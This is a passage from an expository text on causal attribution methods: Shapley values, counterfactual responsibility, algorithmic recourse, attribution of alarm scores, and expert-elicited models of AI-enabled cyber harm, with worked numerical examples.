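The average gives more weight to common values. Suppose the bank refuses Alice a loan and would have approved an identical applicant from Luxembourg. Her birthplace is a counterfactual cause of the refusal, but the bank would have refused nearly everyone else with her other features, wherever they were born. Birthplace therefore gets a very low COUNTER score, and the bank should give Alice a different reason.

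COUNTER is zero for both faults in the alarm example, so Bertossi and colleagues extend it with contingencies:

RESP = (output after the contingent changes − average output when the factor then varies) / (1 + number of contingent changes)

The contingent changes must leave the output as it was. RESP uses the smallest set of these changes that gives a nonzero score, with the values that make the score highest. With the second fault repaired, the alarm still sounds. If each fault occurs independently in 10% of cases, letting the first fault vary then gives an average output of 0.1, so RESP is (1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45 for each fault. This is slightly below 1/2 because the randomly drawn value is sometimes also a fault.

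The alarm sounds in 19% of cases, so whichever fault comes first raises the score by 0.81, from 0.19 to 1, and the second adds nothing. SHAP averages over both orders and gives each fault 0.405. Bertossi and colleagues prove that COUNTER, divided by the number of factors, is the part of a factor's SHAP value that comes from orders in which that factor is last.

Both scores need cases that match on every input except one, and real records may contain none. If the only match is the applicant's own record, the average output equals the current output and the score is zero. Bertossi and colleagues conclude that RESP is meaningless when the records are the only source of comparison cases. They also try drawing each input independently, but this ignores correlations between inputs and so creates some impossible combinations.

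They describe RESP as grounded in causality and SHAP as having no causal semantics. That is fair if the causes are causes of the model's output. Suppose a score of 10 or more triggers an inspection, and the factory's score is 14. Removing the reports lowers it to 2, so the reports have a responsibility of 1 for the inspection. Removing understaffing while keeping all 4 reports lowers the score only to 12, so understaffing makes a difference only if the number of reports is also reduced. With 3 reports, the score is 11 with understaffing and 9 without it, so this contingency of one change gives understaffing a responsibility of 1/2. For the injuries, understaffing has a responsibility of 1 and the reports have 0. The same definition of responsibility gives opposite rankings because the first uses equations for the score and the second uses equations for what happens in the factory.

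### Do interacting causes have shares?

Even someone who knew exactly how the harm came about might be unable to divide it among its causes. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; reprinted from 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to ask how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

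Geneticists had tried to avoid this problem by asking about variation instead. The analysis of variance divides people's differences from the average into parts associated with their genes, their environment and the interaction between the two. Lewontin objects that this replaces the original question with a different one, almost unnoticed, and that the answer depends on the population studied.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of fowl that develop yellow shanks if they have particular genes and also eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees yellow shanks in only one, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some of the birds, and concludes that the trait is environmental. On a third farm, where half the birds have the genes and half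 of each group eats yellow corn, genes, diet and their interaction would each account for a third of the variance. The biology is the same on all three farms, but the contribution attributed to each factor depends on how genes and diet vary among the birds.

An attribution that splits a score's difference from a baseline among the factors makes the same substitution, and the choice of baseline affects the result much as the choice of farm does.

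Lewontin also argues that shares of variance don't predict what an action will do. Suppose two varieties of a plant grow equally tall at the usual temperature but respond to heat in opposite ways. Keeping all the plants hot removes the variation in temperature but makes their heights differ more. A trait may also be entirely heritable in a population today and still change completely when the environment does. For example, a change of diet can prevent the intellectual disability that phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, would otherwise cause. The genetic share can even include the effects of discrimination. If genes affect skin colour and employers discriminate by it, economic success will appear heritable in the analysis.

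Lewontin grants an exception when the effects of the causes simply add, meaning that each cause has the same effect regardless of the others. The shares then describe how the causes work as well as how the population varies. But he warns that a small interaction in one population is poor evidence that the effects simply add, because that population may cover only a narrow range of conditions.

Rothman and Greenland come to a similar conclusion from the study of disease. They define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set as a component cause. Removing any one component prevents the case. They illustrate what follows with these hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years:

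| | No alcohol | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

If all the differences are causal, the rate among people who smoke and drink would be 3 instead of 12 if they didn't smoke, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they didn't drink, the rate would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. The percentages add up to 142% because some cases need both causes and count towards each.

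The total can go far higher when there are more causes. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in a paper that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious. The estimate may well have been too high, but subtracting the other causes from 100% can't show that, because the same case can have several causes.

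Overall rates can also hide interactions between causes. Pearce and Greenland (2022) describe a group of two people. One falls ill if exposed to either of two hazards, and the other falls ill only if exposed to both. Each hazard alone makes half the group ill and both together make everyone ill, so the two separate rates of 50% add up to the combined rate of 100%. The hazards interact in both people, since they are redundant in one and jointly necessary in the other, but the overall rates would be the same if each person were vulnerable to only one hazard, a different one for each.

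### Shares by convention

It can still be reasonable to divide the harm if the division has a stated purpose. The cancer rate is 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink and 12 among people who do both. The Shapley value divides the 11 extra cases into 6 for smoking and 5 for alcohol. This would be a reasonable rule if tobacco and alcohol companies had to share the cost of treating those cases, because it covers the whole cost without requiring anyone to identify six patients whose cancer came from tobacco alone. A health ministry choosing between campaigns should instead use the number of cases each could prevent among people who do both, which is 9 for an anti-smoking campaign and 8 for an anti-drinking campaign.

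People also use attributable fractions to summarise what researchers know, without proposing an intervention. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, estimates that the major risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer have been used to imply that 75% of the disease remains unexplained. This can be a useful summary, but undiscovered causes could contribute to more than 75% of cases, because they may also take part in cases that the known factors account for.

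The defence by convention seems right to me as an answer to the claim that such divisions are always meaningless, but a division must also suit its stated purpose. Lewontin himself names two legitimate uses for the analysis of variance in human genetics: predicting how fast selection will change a population and reconstructing past selection. He points out that the simple split between genes and environment is useless for both, because they require a finer breakdown of the genetic part.

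### When advice changes more than one input

For someone whom a model has turned down, the purpose is usually to get a different result next time. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that lends if

salary + 5 × bank balance − $225,000

is positive. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. Two counterfactual explanations are that the bank would have lent to someone with the same balance and a salary of $100,000, or with the same salary and a balance of $30,000.

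But people save part of what they earn. Suppose that

balance = 0.3 × salary + noise

The noise for this applicant is $2,500. A raise to $85,000 would increase the balance to $28,000 and bring the bank's total to exactly $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000). The applicant therefore needs a raise of just over $10,000, not $25,000. An extra dollar of salary has a direct effect of $1 on the bank's total and a total effect of $2.50.

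In that case the advice only asks for too much, but it can also fail completely if another input responds in the opposite direction. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who use a model to choose a site for a rice paddy, where each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by 1°C. If the model added 2 points per 100 metres and 2 points per degree, moving the paddy uphill would not change the score, even though the attribution correctly gives altitude a positive weight.

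Karimi and colleagues prove that acting only on the inputs that differ in a counterfactual explanation generally produces the promised result if and only if those inputs have no effect on other variables in the model. Otherwise the person must also hold the affected variables in place, which may be difficult or impossible. They propose searching for the least demanding set of actions instead of the nearest favourable set of inputs. This means predicting how the downstream variables would respond to each candidate set of actions, then checking the model's decision.

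Predicting how changing a factor would affect the outcome requires the causal equations and the absence of hidden common causes, conditions that are hard for a bank to meet. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also reports a method that succeeds with high probability and needs only a diagram of which variables affect which. Galhotra and colleagues also use a diagram, together with past data, and attach a probability to each statement. For one rejected applicant, they estimate a 28% chance that the algorithm would have approved the loan if its purpose had been furniture. That estimate is more useful to the applicant than a contribution in points, and it doesn't promise approval.

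### What the EU Court of Justice said about varying the data

European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that means for a credit score in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

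The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

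The Court said that the Austrian court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which permits such an explanation but doesn't require one. The suggestion is sensible because the right is mainly meant to let people challenge the decision. "Equal weighting" gives her little to challenge, since a factor's contribution also depends on how far her value is from the comparison value. If the company tells her that a different address would have changed the result, she can check the address or object to its use.

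A statement of this kind describes the calculation. The judgment doesn't require the company to work out how changing one item would affect her other data, or whether it would make her more likely to pay her bills. It also doesn't specify how many items to vary at a time. If two items in her record were each enough for a refusal, varying either one alone would not change the result, and a company that reported only single variations could truthfully tell her that neither item made a difference. To give her something to contest, the company would have to vary both together.

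## Explaining a change in risk with a causal model

So far, the company's weekly score has changed only because its inputs did. Over several months, the inputs, the process that produces them and the scoring formula may all change. Suppose the company does three things between spring and autumn:

- It opens another service to the internet, so exposure in an average week rises from 2 to 3.
- It installs more sensitive detection software. The equation for alerts was exposure − 1 and is now 2 × exposure − 1.
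- It raises the weight of an alert in the score from 10 points to 15.

Alerts in an average week rise from 1 to 5, and the score rises from 50 to 120. An attribution to the two inputs can't properly divide this 70-point increase, because neither the new software nor the new weight is an input.

### Clinical alerts

A hospital early-warning system recalculates each patient's risk as new results arrive and alerts a doctor when the risk rises sharply. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, developed methods for explaining such alerts. They assume a doctor last saw the patient 12 hours after admission. The system sends an alert if, during the next 12 hours, the predicted risk of dying in hospital reaches at least 20% and at least 1.5 times its earlier value. Hundreds of new results may have arrived by then, so the explanation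 lists only three laboratory results or vital signs, all recorded since the doctor's visit.

A list restricted to recent results can still include a heart rate that was already high, which doesn't explain an increase in risk. The method that did best, temporal integrated gradients, compares each new result with the last one from before the period. Suppose a patient's temperature was 100.1°F at 1 pm, 100.2°F at 2 pm and 100.9°F at 3 pm, and the doctor wants to know why the risk rose after 1:30. The baseline then has 100.1°F at all three times. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the actual results, like the integrated gradients described earlier.

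An intensive-care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether the listed results showed that the patient had got worse. They accepted 57% of the results chosen by temporal integrated gradients, 52% of those chosen by a simpler method that looks up how strongly each result is associated with death, and 24% of recent results chosen at random. The difference between 57% and 52% is well within the margin of error.

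These methods leave out anything that happened before the doctor's visit, such as a drug whose effects appear later. They also don't model what produced the test results. For example, Hardt and colleagues found that a lung volume of 500 ml, which is normal, was associated with high risk. Doctors more often set a ventilator to a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, when a case is serious, so the reading partly reflects the doctor's judgement. Having a test result at all can also be a sign of risk, because worried doctors order more tests. The baseline keeps the times of the tests and changes only their values, so none of the increase can be attributed to extra testing, and the contributions may not add up to the rise in risk between the two dates.

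The scoring model also stays the same throughout. The alerts came from a different model than the one Hardt and colleagues explained, so the ratings are evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful to the alerts.

### Changed inputs and a changed formula

Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, treat the scoring formula as one more factor. For the company, this means running both formulas on both sets of inputs:

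| | Spring inputs | Autumn inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Spring formula | 50 | 95 |
| Autumn formula | 55 | 120 |

The new formula adds 5 points with the spring inputs and 25 with the autumn inputs, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. The new inputs add 45 points under the old formula and 65 under the new one, so their Shapley value is 55. Because the score is a weighted sum, multiplying each input's change by its average weight splits the 55 into 4 × 12.5 = 50 points for alerts and 1 × 5 = 5 points for exposure. This is Kitagawa's two-component method, applied to a single case instead of a group.

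Budhathoki and colleagues tried the method on survey data about 595 heads of American households. The average logarithm of their earnings was about 9% higher in the 1982 survey than in the 1976 survey. They fitted a linear model to each survey and attributed about 76% of the rise to the change in the model and 24% to changes in the inputs, mainly years of work experience. They attributed none of the rise to education because nobody's education had changed.

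The 76% is hard to interpret. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26. But a lower coefficient reduces predicted earnings, so it can't explain a positive contribution, and other coefficients must have risen by enough to outweigh it. The inputs also don't include the price level, so unless the earnings were adjusted for inflation, a general rise in wages and prices would count as a change in the model. The model's contribution therefore includes the effects of everything that changed between the surveys but isn't among the inputs.

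The contributions also depend on how often they are reported. If the company had changed its formula first and issued a report immediately, the formula's contribution would have been 5 points in that report, and the inputs' contribution would have been 65 points in the next. In a single report for the whole period, the contributions are 15 and 55. Budhathoki and colleagues suggest following the actual order of the changes when there is one, which seems sensible if the company knows when it made each change.

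Changes can also cancel out. If a formula changes from x to −x while x changes from 1 to −1, the output stays at 1, and the formula and the input each get a contribution of zero.

### Changes in the process behind the inputs

Alerts got 50 of the company's 70 points, but the extra alerts came partly from the new service and partly from the new software. Separating these effects requires a causal model of how alerts arise. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), by Budhathoki, Janzing and two co-authors, proposes a way to use such a model to explain a change in a variable's distribution, or in a property of the distribution such as its average. The method treats each variable's mechanism, meaning its distribution given its direct causes, as a factor in the change. Budhathoki and colleagues summarise the method in their later paper.

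An analyst replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and lets each replacement affect everything downstream. With the spring formula, the company's average week looks like this:

| Mechanisms replaced | Exposure | Alerts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Exposure | 3 | 2 | 65 |
| Alerts | 2 | 3 | 70 |
| Both | 3 | 5 | 95 |

Exposure adds 15 points if it changes first and 25 if it changes second, for an average of 20. The remaining 25 of the 45 points go to the mechanism for alerts, which changed because of the software. Plain attribution instead gives 5 points to exposure and 40 to alerts.

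An analyst can add the scoring formula as a third factor. The full 70 points then divide into 24.17 for the new service, 31.67 for the software and 14.17 for the new weight, with a small rounding difference. This division has one part for each change the company made, so it's probably the most useful for its managers.

### Explaining a single day

An average week may be a poor guide to one unusual day. In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) studied unusual days in a Microsoft system that matches ads to web searches. Their metric, the average number of ads matched to each query, isn't a risk score, but the same method could be used to explain a risk score.

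Sharma and colleagues fit an equation for each variable that depends on others, and treat the gap between the predicted and observed values as that day's noise. They then set some inputs to their values on a reference day, the same weekday one week earlier, and calculate the causal counterfactual, as in the earlier example of the company's exposure. They repeat this for many sets of inputs and combine the differences with the Shapley formula.

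The contributions add up to the difference between the day's metric and what it would have been with the reference day's inputs and the same noise. If the noise differed between the two days, the contributions do not explain the part of the change due to that difference. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a reference day with similar conditions.

The study used logs from July 6 to December 28, 2021, covering nearly 250 query categories. The inputs for each category were the number of queries and the number of available ads. The overall metric is an average across categories, weighted by their number of queries, so it can be hard to predict whether increasing an input will raise or lower it. For example, if one category has 10 ads per query, another has 2, and each gets 100 queries, the average is 6. Doubling the queries in the second category lowers the average to 4.7.

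On November 26, the day after Thanksgiving, the metric was 18.3% higher than a week earlier. Changes in queries contributed 13.5 percentage points and changes in ads contributed 4.8. People made fewer searches about health, law and business, which tend to match few ads, so the average went up.

On December 4, the metric rose by only about 1% because two large effects mostly offset each other. Changes in ads added 6.5 points, including 4.5 from the internet and telecom category, while changes in queries subtracted 5.6. The largest negative contribution from queries, −1.7 points, came from hobbies and leisure. December 4 is International Cheetah Day, and searches about cheetahs made up more than 70% of that category's extra queries. At the time, the category had far fewer ads per query than average.

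The cheetah example also shows a weakness in the causal model, which treats a category's queries and ads as independent. Sharma and colleagues counted an ad towards a category if any query in that category contained one of the ad's keywords. New searches could therefore increase the number of ads counted, even if advertisers changed nothing. The hobbies category's ads contributed +0.6 points that day, but cheetah-related queries accounted for 86% of the category's increase in ads, so some of those 0.6 points may be due to the queries.

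Nobody knows the true contributions on a real day, so Sharma and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. They changed two of ten categories and checked whether each method gave the highest score to the one that should matter more. Counterfactual-Shapley identified the correct category almost every time for changes in ads and 70–80% of the time for changes in queries. No other method, including ordinary Shapley values, exceeded 50%. But Counterfactual-Shapley used a separate equation for each category, while the other Shapley methods used a less accurate model of the overall metric. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better predictions and how much from the counterfactual calculation.

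### Separate credit for equations and noise

The methods above that replace a variable's mechanism treat the mechanism as a single factor, even when more than one thing about it has changed. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (Takada and Shingaki, 2026) splits each mechanism in two. Takada and Shingaki, who work at Toshiba, want to explain industrial alarms soon after they go off, when there is little data from the incident.

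Takada and Shingaki start with two structural causal models that have the same variables. The source model describes normal operation, and the target model describes the incident. Each variable contributes two factors, its equation and its noise distribution, so d variables give 2d factors, which they call "players". A hybrid model takes some equations and noise distributions from the target and the rest from the source. The analyst calculates the average alarm score in each hybrid and uses the Shapley formula to turn these averages into a contribution for each factor.

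Here is a small made-up example. A machine has a pressure sensor and a temperature sensor, both measured as deviations from normal, and

temperature = b × pressure + noise

The alarm score is the square of the temperature deviation. With independent noise that averages zero, the average score is

b² × (variance of pressure) + (variance of the temperature's noise)

In normal operation, b and both variances are 1, so the average score is 2. During the incident, b is 2, the variance of pressure is 2 and the variance of the temperature's noise is 3, so the average score is 4 × 2 + 3 = 11.

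The risk score increases by 9 points. Changing the temperature's equation alone adds 3, changing the pressure's noise alone adds 1, and changing both adds 7, so their interaction adds 3. Splitting the interaction equally gives contributions of 4.5 for the temperature's equation and 2.5 for the pressure's noise. Changing the temperature's noise adds the remaining 2, regardless of what else changes. An attribution to the sensor readings would give all 9 points to temperature, because the score uses only that reading.

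This describes an average over the incident. For a single event, Takada and Shingaki infer the noise behind that event and use it in place of the target's noise laws. Averaging these single-event contributions over all the events the target model could produce gives the contributions for the incident as a whole.

### When two changes in one component cancel out

The split can change which repair looks best. Suppose an alarm score has risen by 4 points, with these contributions:

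| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Component A's equation | −4 |
| Component A's noise | +5 |
| Component B's noise | +3 |

Component A might be a pump that now responds less to upstream fluctuations, which lowers the score by 4, but vibrates more by itself, which raises it by 5. If each component gets a single contribution, A gets 1 and B gets 3, so an engineer would start with B.

The effects in this example are additive. Restoring B's noise to normal lowers the score by 3 points, which leaves it 1 point above normal. Restoring A's noise lowers the score by 5 points, which leaves it 1 point below normal and clears the alarm. The best repair is therefore in A, even though A ranked lower than B.

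Takada and Shingaki simulated 100 systems with this pattern. The separate contributions led to the right repair every time, and the combined ones never did. They also built a reversed version of each system, in which the component's equation raises the score and its noise lowers it. The combined contributions are the same in both versions, but the right repair is different, so any rule based on them alone will be right in at most half the cases.

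The researchers designed these systems to produce the problem, so the 100% and 0% don't indicate how often it occurs in practice. The combined figure is correct for some decisions. If the only option is to replace A entirely, the new pump will also respond normally to upstream fluctuations, and the score will fall by just 1 point. Replacing B would then be better. The separate figures are useful when someone can fix either the noise or the equation without changing the other.

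### An exact calculation without trying every hybrid

A system with 500 variables has 1,000 factors and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hybrids. Takada and Shingaki avoid calculating them all by restricting the method to linear equations and quadratic scores, which contain no terms above the second degree. Many standard industrial alarm scores are quadratic. Under these restrictions, the average score depends only on the variables' means, variances and covariances, which can be calculated by going through the variables in causal order.

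The next step is to imagine switching each factor to its target state with probability t, independently of the others. In the temperature example, the average score is then

(1 + 3t) × (1 + t) + (1 + 2t)

The first bracket is the average of b², the second is the variance of pressure, and the third is the variance of the temperature's noise. The contribution of the temperature's equation is the rate at which the score changes with that factor's own probability, 3 × (1 + t), averaged from t = 0 to t = 1. This average is 4.5, as before. For the pressure's noise, the rate is 1 + 3t, which averages 2.5.

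In a larger system, one forward pass through the variables gives the average score at a given t, and one backward pass gives the rates of change for all 2d factors. The two passes take time proportional to d³ for each value of t. Each rate is a polynomial in t, so a standard integration rule can find its exact average from d values of t. The total time is therefore proportional to d⁴, and doubling the number of variables makes the computation take about 16 times as long.

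With 1,000 factors, the calculation took about 11 minutes on a laptop processor, and no other method tested finished within the 1,000-second limit. The result is exact for the two models it is given, apart from rounding, but the models may be wrong.

### Estimating the models from little data

The target model is harder to estimate because an alarm may provide only a few dozen measurements. Takada and Shingaki first fit the source model to plentiful data from normal operation. They then use the incident data to estimate only how the equations have changed, with a method that favours small changes. This works best when the total change is small. They estimate the noise from measurements they did not use to fit the equations.

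Takada and Shingaki tested their method on 30 simulated systems with 100 variables each. In every system, five equations and five noise laws had changed in ways that affected the score, and others had changed in a part of the system that did not affect it. With 10,000 normal measurements and 100 from the incident, the method's five highest-ranked equations included, on average, 69% of the five whose changes affected the score. Picking five at random would find 5%. Ranking equations by how much their coefficients had changed found 46%, and estimating the target model from the incident data alone found 39%. For noise laws, their method found 52%. With only 20 incident measurements, it found about one in five of each.

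The sizes of the contributions were much less accurate than the rankings. Even with 100 incident measurements, the errors for the equations added up to 1.1 times the total size of the true contributions, and the errors for the noise laws added up to 4.1 times. An engineer could use the ranking to decide what to inspect first, but shouldn't take "5 points from noise" literally.

### Tests on physical equipment

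Takada and Shingaki also used data from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a light source, polarising filters and sensors. Experimenters had changed one known setting at a time, and the alarm score covered 22 measured channels. The method ranked the changed setting first in all 16 cases. A version that kept the normal equations did so in 14, and a method that ranked channels by their contribution to the observed score did so in 12.

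When experimenters turned a polarising filter, the filter's own noise law accounted for 49–58% of the total size of the contributions. Equations accounted for 14–32%, nearly all of it further along the light path, even though the laws of optics hadn't changed. The brightness behind two filters depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them, so the best straight-line approximation has a different slope at different angles. A linear method can therefore show a changed equation when the same physical law applies over a new range.

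The results on other data were weaker. In a wind tunnel, Takada and Shingaki's method ranked the changed setting first in 81% of 26 cases and always put it in the top three. Two simpler methods, which only measure how much each variable's behaviour has shifted, ranked it first every time. For cells treated with drugs that affect particular proteins, their method put the right protein first in one of seven cases and in the top three in three. No other method put it in the top three more often. Takada and Shingaki note that these data probably involve hidden causes and nonlinear biology, which their method doesn't cover.

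### Causal methods that compare cases under one model

Other causal versions of the Shapley value keep all the equations fixed. Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, explain one prediction by setting some inputs through intervention and letting the others respond. In the earlier factory example, understaffing produces 4 near-miss reports, and the score is 2 × understaffing + 3 × reports. If understaffing comes first, it adds all 14 points, because the reports follow from it. If the reports come first, they add 12 and understaffing adds 2. Averaging the two orders gives causal Shapley values of 8 for understaffing and 6 for the reports, instead of the earlier 2 and 12.

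Do-Shapley values use the same kind of intervention but explain the average of a real outcome. For the factory injuries, they assign all 5 units of harm to understaffing and none to the reports.

Neither method can attribute a change in the score to a changed equation. If the factory made reporting easier and an understaffed week produced 6 reports instead of 4, the score for such a week would rise from 14 to 20. Both methods could describe the old week or the new one, but neither has a factor for the change in reporting. Sharma and colleagues add that do-Shapley averages over the noise, so it isn't suited to explaining what happened on a particular day.

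Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, also work with a single causal model, but explain variation among people. They use data on defendants from COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The outcome they explain is whether a defendant reoffended within two years, not the COMPAS score.

Their causal graph has arrows from age, race and sex to the number of prior offences and the severity of the charge, and from all five to reoffending. To measure the importance of a factor, they simulate each defendant twice, drawing a new value for that factor and leaving all the other noise unchanged. The factor's share is

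variance of the difference between the two outcomes / (2 × variance of the outcome)

The share is 12.8% for age, 5.0% for race and 3.4% for sex. The three together have a share of 16.6%, which is less than the 21.2% sum because each separate share includes that factor's interactions with the others. Sex's share falls from 10.3% among defendants under 25 to 2.6% among those over 45, while race's share rises from 3.5% to 10.0%.

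Lewontin's warning applies to these shares because they describe variation in one population. They don't show how much reoffending would change if someone intervened. They also depend on the graph, in which age, race and sex are independent of each other. If defendants of one race were younger on average, for example, the simulation would not reproduce that pattern. The graph also omits income, neighbourhood and policing. If these differ by race and affect recorded reoffending, their effects may be counted in the share for race. Xiong and Gao say that the graph isn't meant to capture every social or legal mechanism.

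### What happens when the graph is wrong

Every causal attribution in this section depends on the graph. Suppose an analyst at the company reverses the arrow between exposure and alerts, assuming that alerts determine exposure. The records don't rule this out. If the noise is zero, the spring equation alerts = exposure − 1 can be rewritten as exposure = alerts + 1, and the autumn equation can be rearranged in the same way.

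With the arrow reversed and the spring formula, replacing the mechanism for alerts first raises alerts to 5. The old equation then sets exposure to 6, so the score goes from 50 to 110, and the new equation for exposure brings it down to 95. If the equation for exposure changes first, the score falls to 45 and then rises to 95. Averaging the two orders gives:

| Assumed arrow | Exposure | Alerts | Total |
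|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure → alerts (correct) | +20 | +25 | +45 |
| Alerts → exposure (wrong) | −10 | +55 | +45 |

The wrong graph makes opening another service appear to reduce risk. It fits the records perfectly and its contributions add up to 45, so neither check reveals the mistake. The company could reveal it with an experiment by closing a service for a week. Alerts should then fall, which the wrong graph doesn't predict.

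Takada and Shingaki tested software that infers the causal order from data. They simulated ten systems with five variables each and calculated the contributions from the true distributions, so that only a wrong order could cause an error. With 300 measurements, the average error was 0.16 times the total size of the true contributions, and the standard error was also 0.16. With ten systems, those two figures can match only if one system accounts for practically all of the error, so its contributions were wrong by about 1.6 times their true total. A wrong order can therefore ruin an attribution completely even when the average error is low. With 400 measurements, there was no error. The simulated noise was also of a kind that makes the order easier to infer. If all the equations are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, data from a single period can fit either causal direction equally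 well.

Hidden common causes create a similar problem. Suppose alerts follow exposure only because a growing company both opens more services and attracts more attackers. The records could look the same, and the method would still attribute 20 of the 45 points to exposure. But closing the new service would remove only the 5 points that exposure adds directly, because the attackers would stay.

The methods that replace mechanisms also assume that each mechanism can change while the others stay the same. If a single software update had both opened the new service and made detection more sensitive, the score of 65 for the new service with the old detection would describe a state the company could never have been in. It would then be better to treat the update as one factor and give it all 45 points.

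## Attribution in numerical estimates of AI risk

The company could count its break-ins and look up what they cost. People who estimate the harm from AI misuse have no such records, because they often want to know what criminals would do with AI systems that don't exist yet. Their formula is still much like the company's:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × success probability × harm per success

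In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the organisation SaferAI describe a method that starts with choosing a scenario and estimating the four factors for attackers without AI. They then choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems, and ask experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could do those tasks. Finally, they combine the answers in a simulation.

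Experts judge how benchmark results relate to crime. An expert reads a benchmark task and assumes it is the hardest one an AI can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The expert then estimates, for example, the chance that a criminal group with full access to this AI could develop a certain kind of malware. For each factor, the experts repeat this with about five tasks of increasing difficulty. With these estimates, the benchmark results of any new AI system determine a value for every factor.

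### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measure harm in dollars and break the probability of a successful attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. Each step's probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole attack works.

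Nine security experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For each value, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Each expert gave 50 sets of numbers per round, covering ten factors (counting the steps separately) with five tasks for each. For the other scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

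Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. The spread of the totals shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year.

Expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing had the largest relative increase. The estimates were higher still with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The October 2025 figures are already out of date. At that time, the best systems solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, which led Anterola and colleagues to reject Cybench as an indicator.

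In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, the October 2025 AI appeared to reduce the harm. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would get in the attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues also noticed that the model often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which can lower an average by itself. In their simulation, the average of a quantity such as the number of actors is

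average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate runs from 10 to 150 actors, with 20 most likely and an average of 40. The estimate with AI runs from 15 to 35, with 25 most likely and an average of 25. The most likely number of actors has gone up, but the factor's contribution is negative because the top of the range fell from 150 to 35, which lowered the average.

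### Dividing the increase among the factors

Murray and colleagues calculate Shapley values for the logarithm of the expected harm. As with the break-ins, this removes the interactions, so a factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its value with AI to its value without AI. They then express each contribution as a percentage of the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

No single factor contributed the most in every scenario. The same factor could account for most of the change in one scenario and contribute negatively in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, and the language model's reasons included the greater risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

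If AI doubles two factors and leaves the other two unchanged, each doubled factor has a contribution of 50%. The contributions would also be 50% each if AI raised those two factors by only 1%, so the percentages don't measure how much the harm increased. They also don't always add up to 100%. If AI multiplies one factor by 4, another by 2 and a third by 0.5, the contributions are 50%, 25% and −25%.

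The contributions can also add up to a different change from the one in the headline results, because they use each factor's average over all the experts. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a success probability of 0.1, and another expects 300 attacks with a probability of 0.3. They expect 10 and 90 successful attacks, an average of 50, which is the kind of total the simulation produces. The attribution instead divides up the average number of attacks multiplied by the average probability, which is 200 × 0.2 = 40.

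Uncertainty in the inputs is a bigger problem. In the one scenario that both humans and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If the humans expected the number of actors to triple, an estimate 70% lower would be 0.9 times the baseline, and that factor's contribution would change from positive to negative. The human and model estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. Eight of the nine scenarios have no human estimates of the effect of AI.

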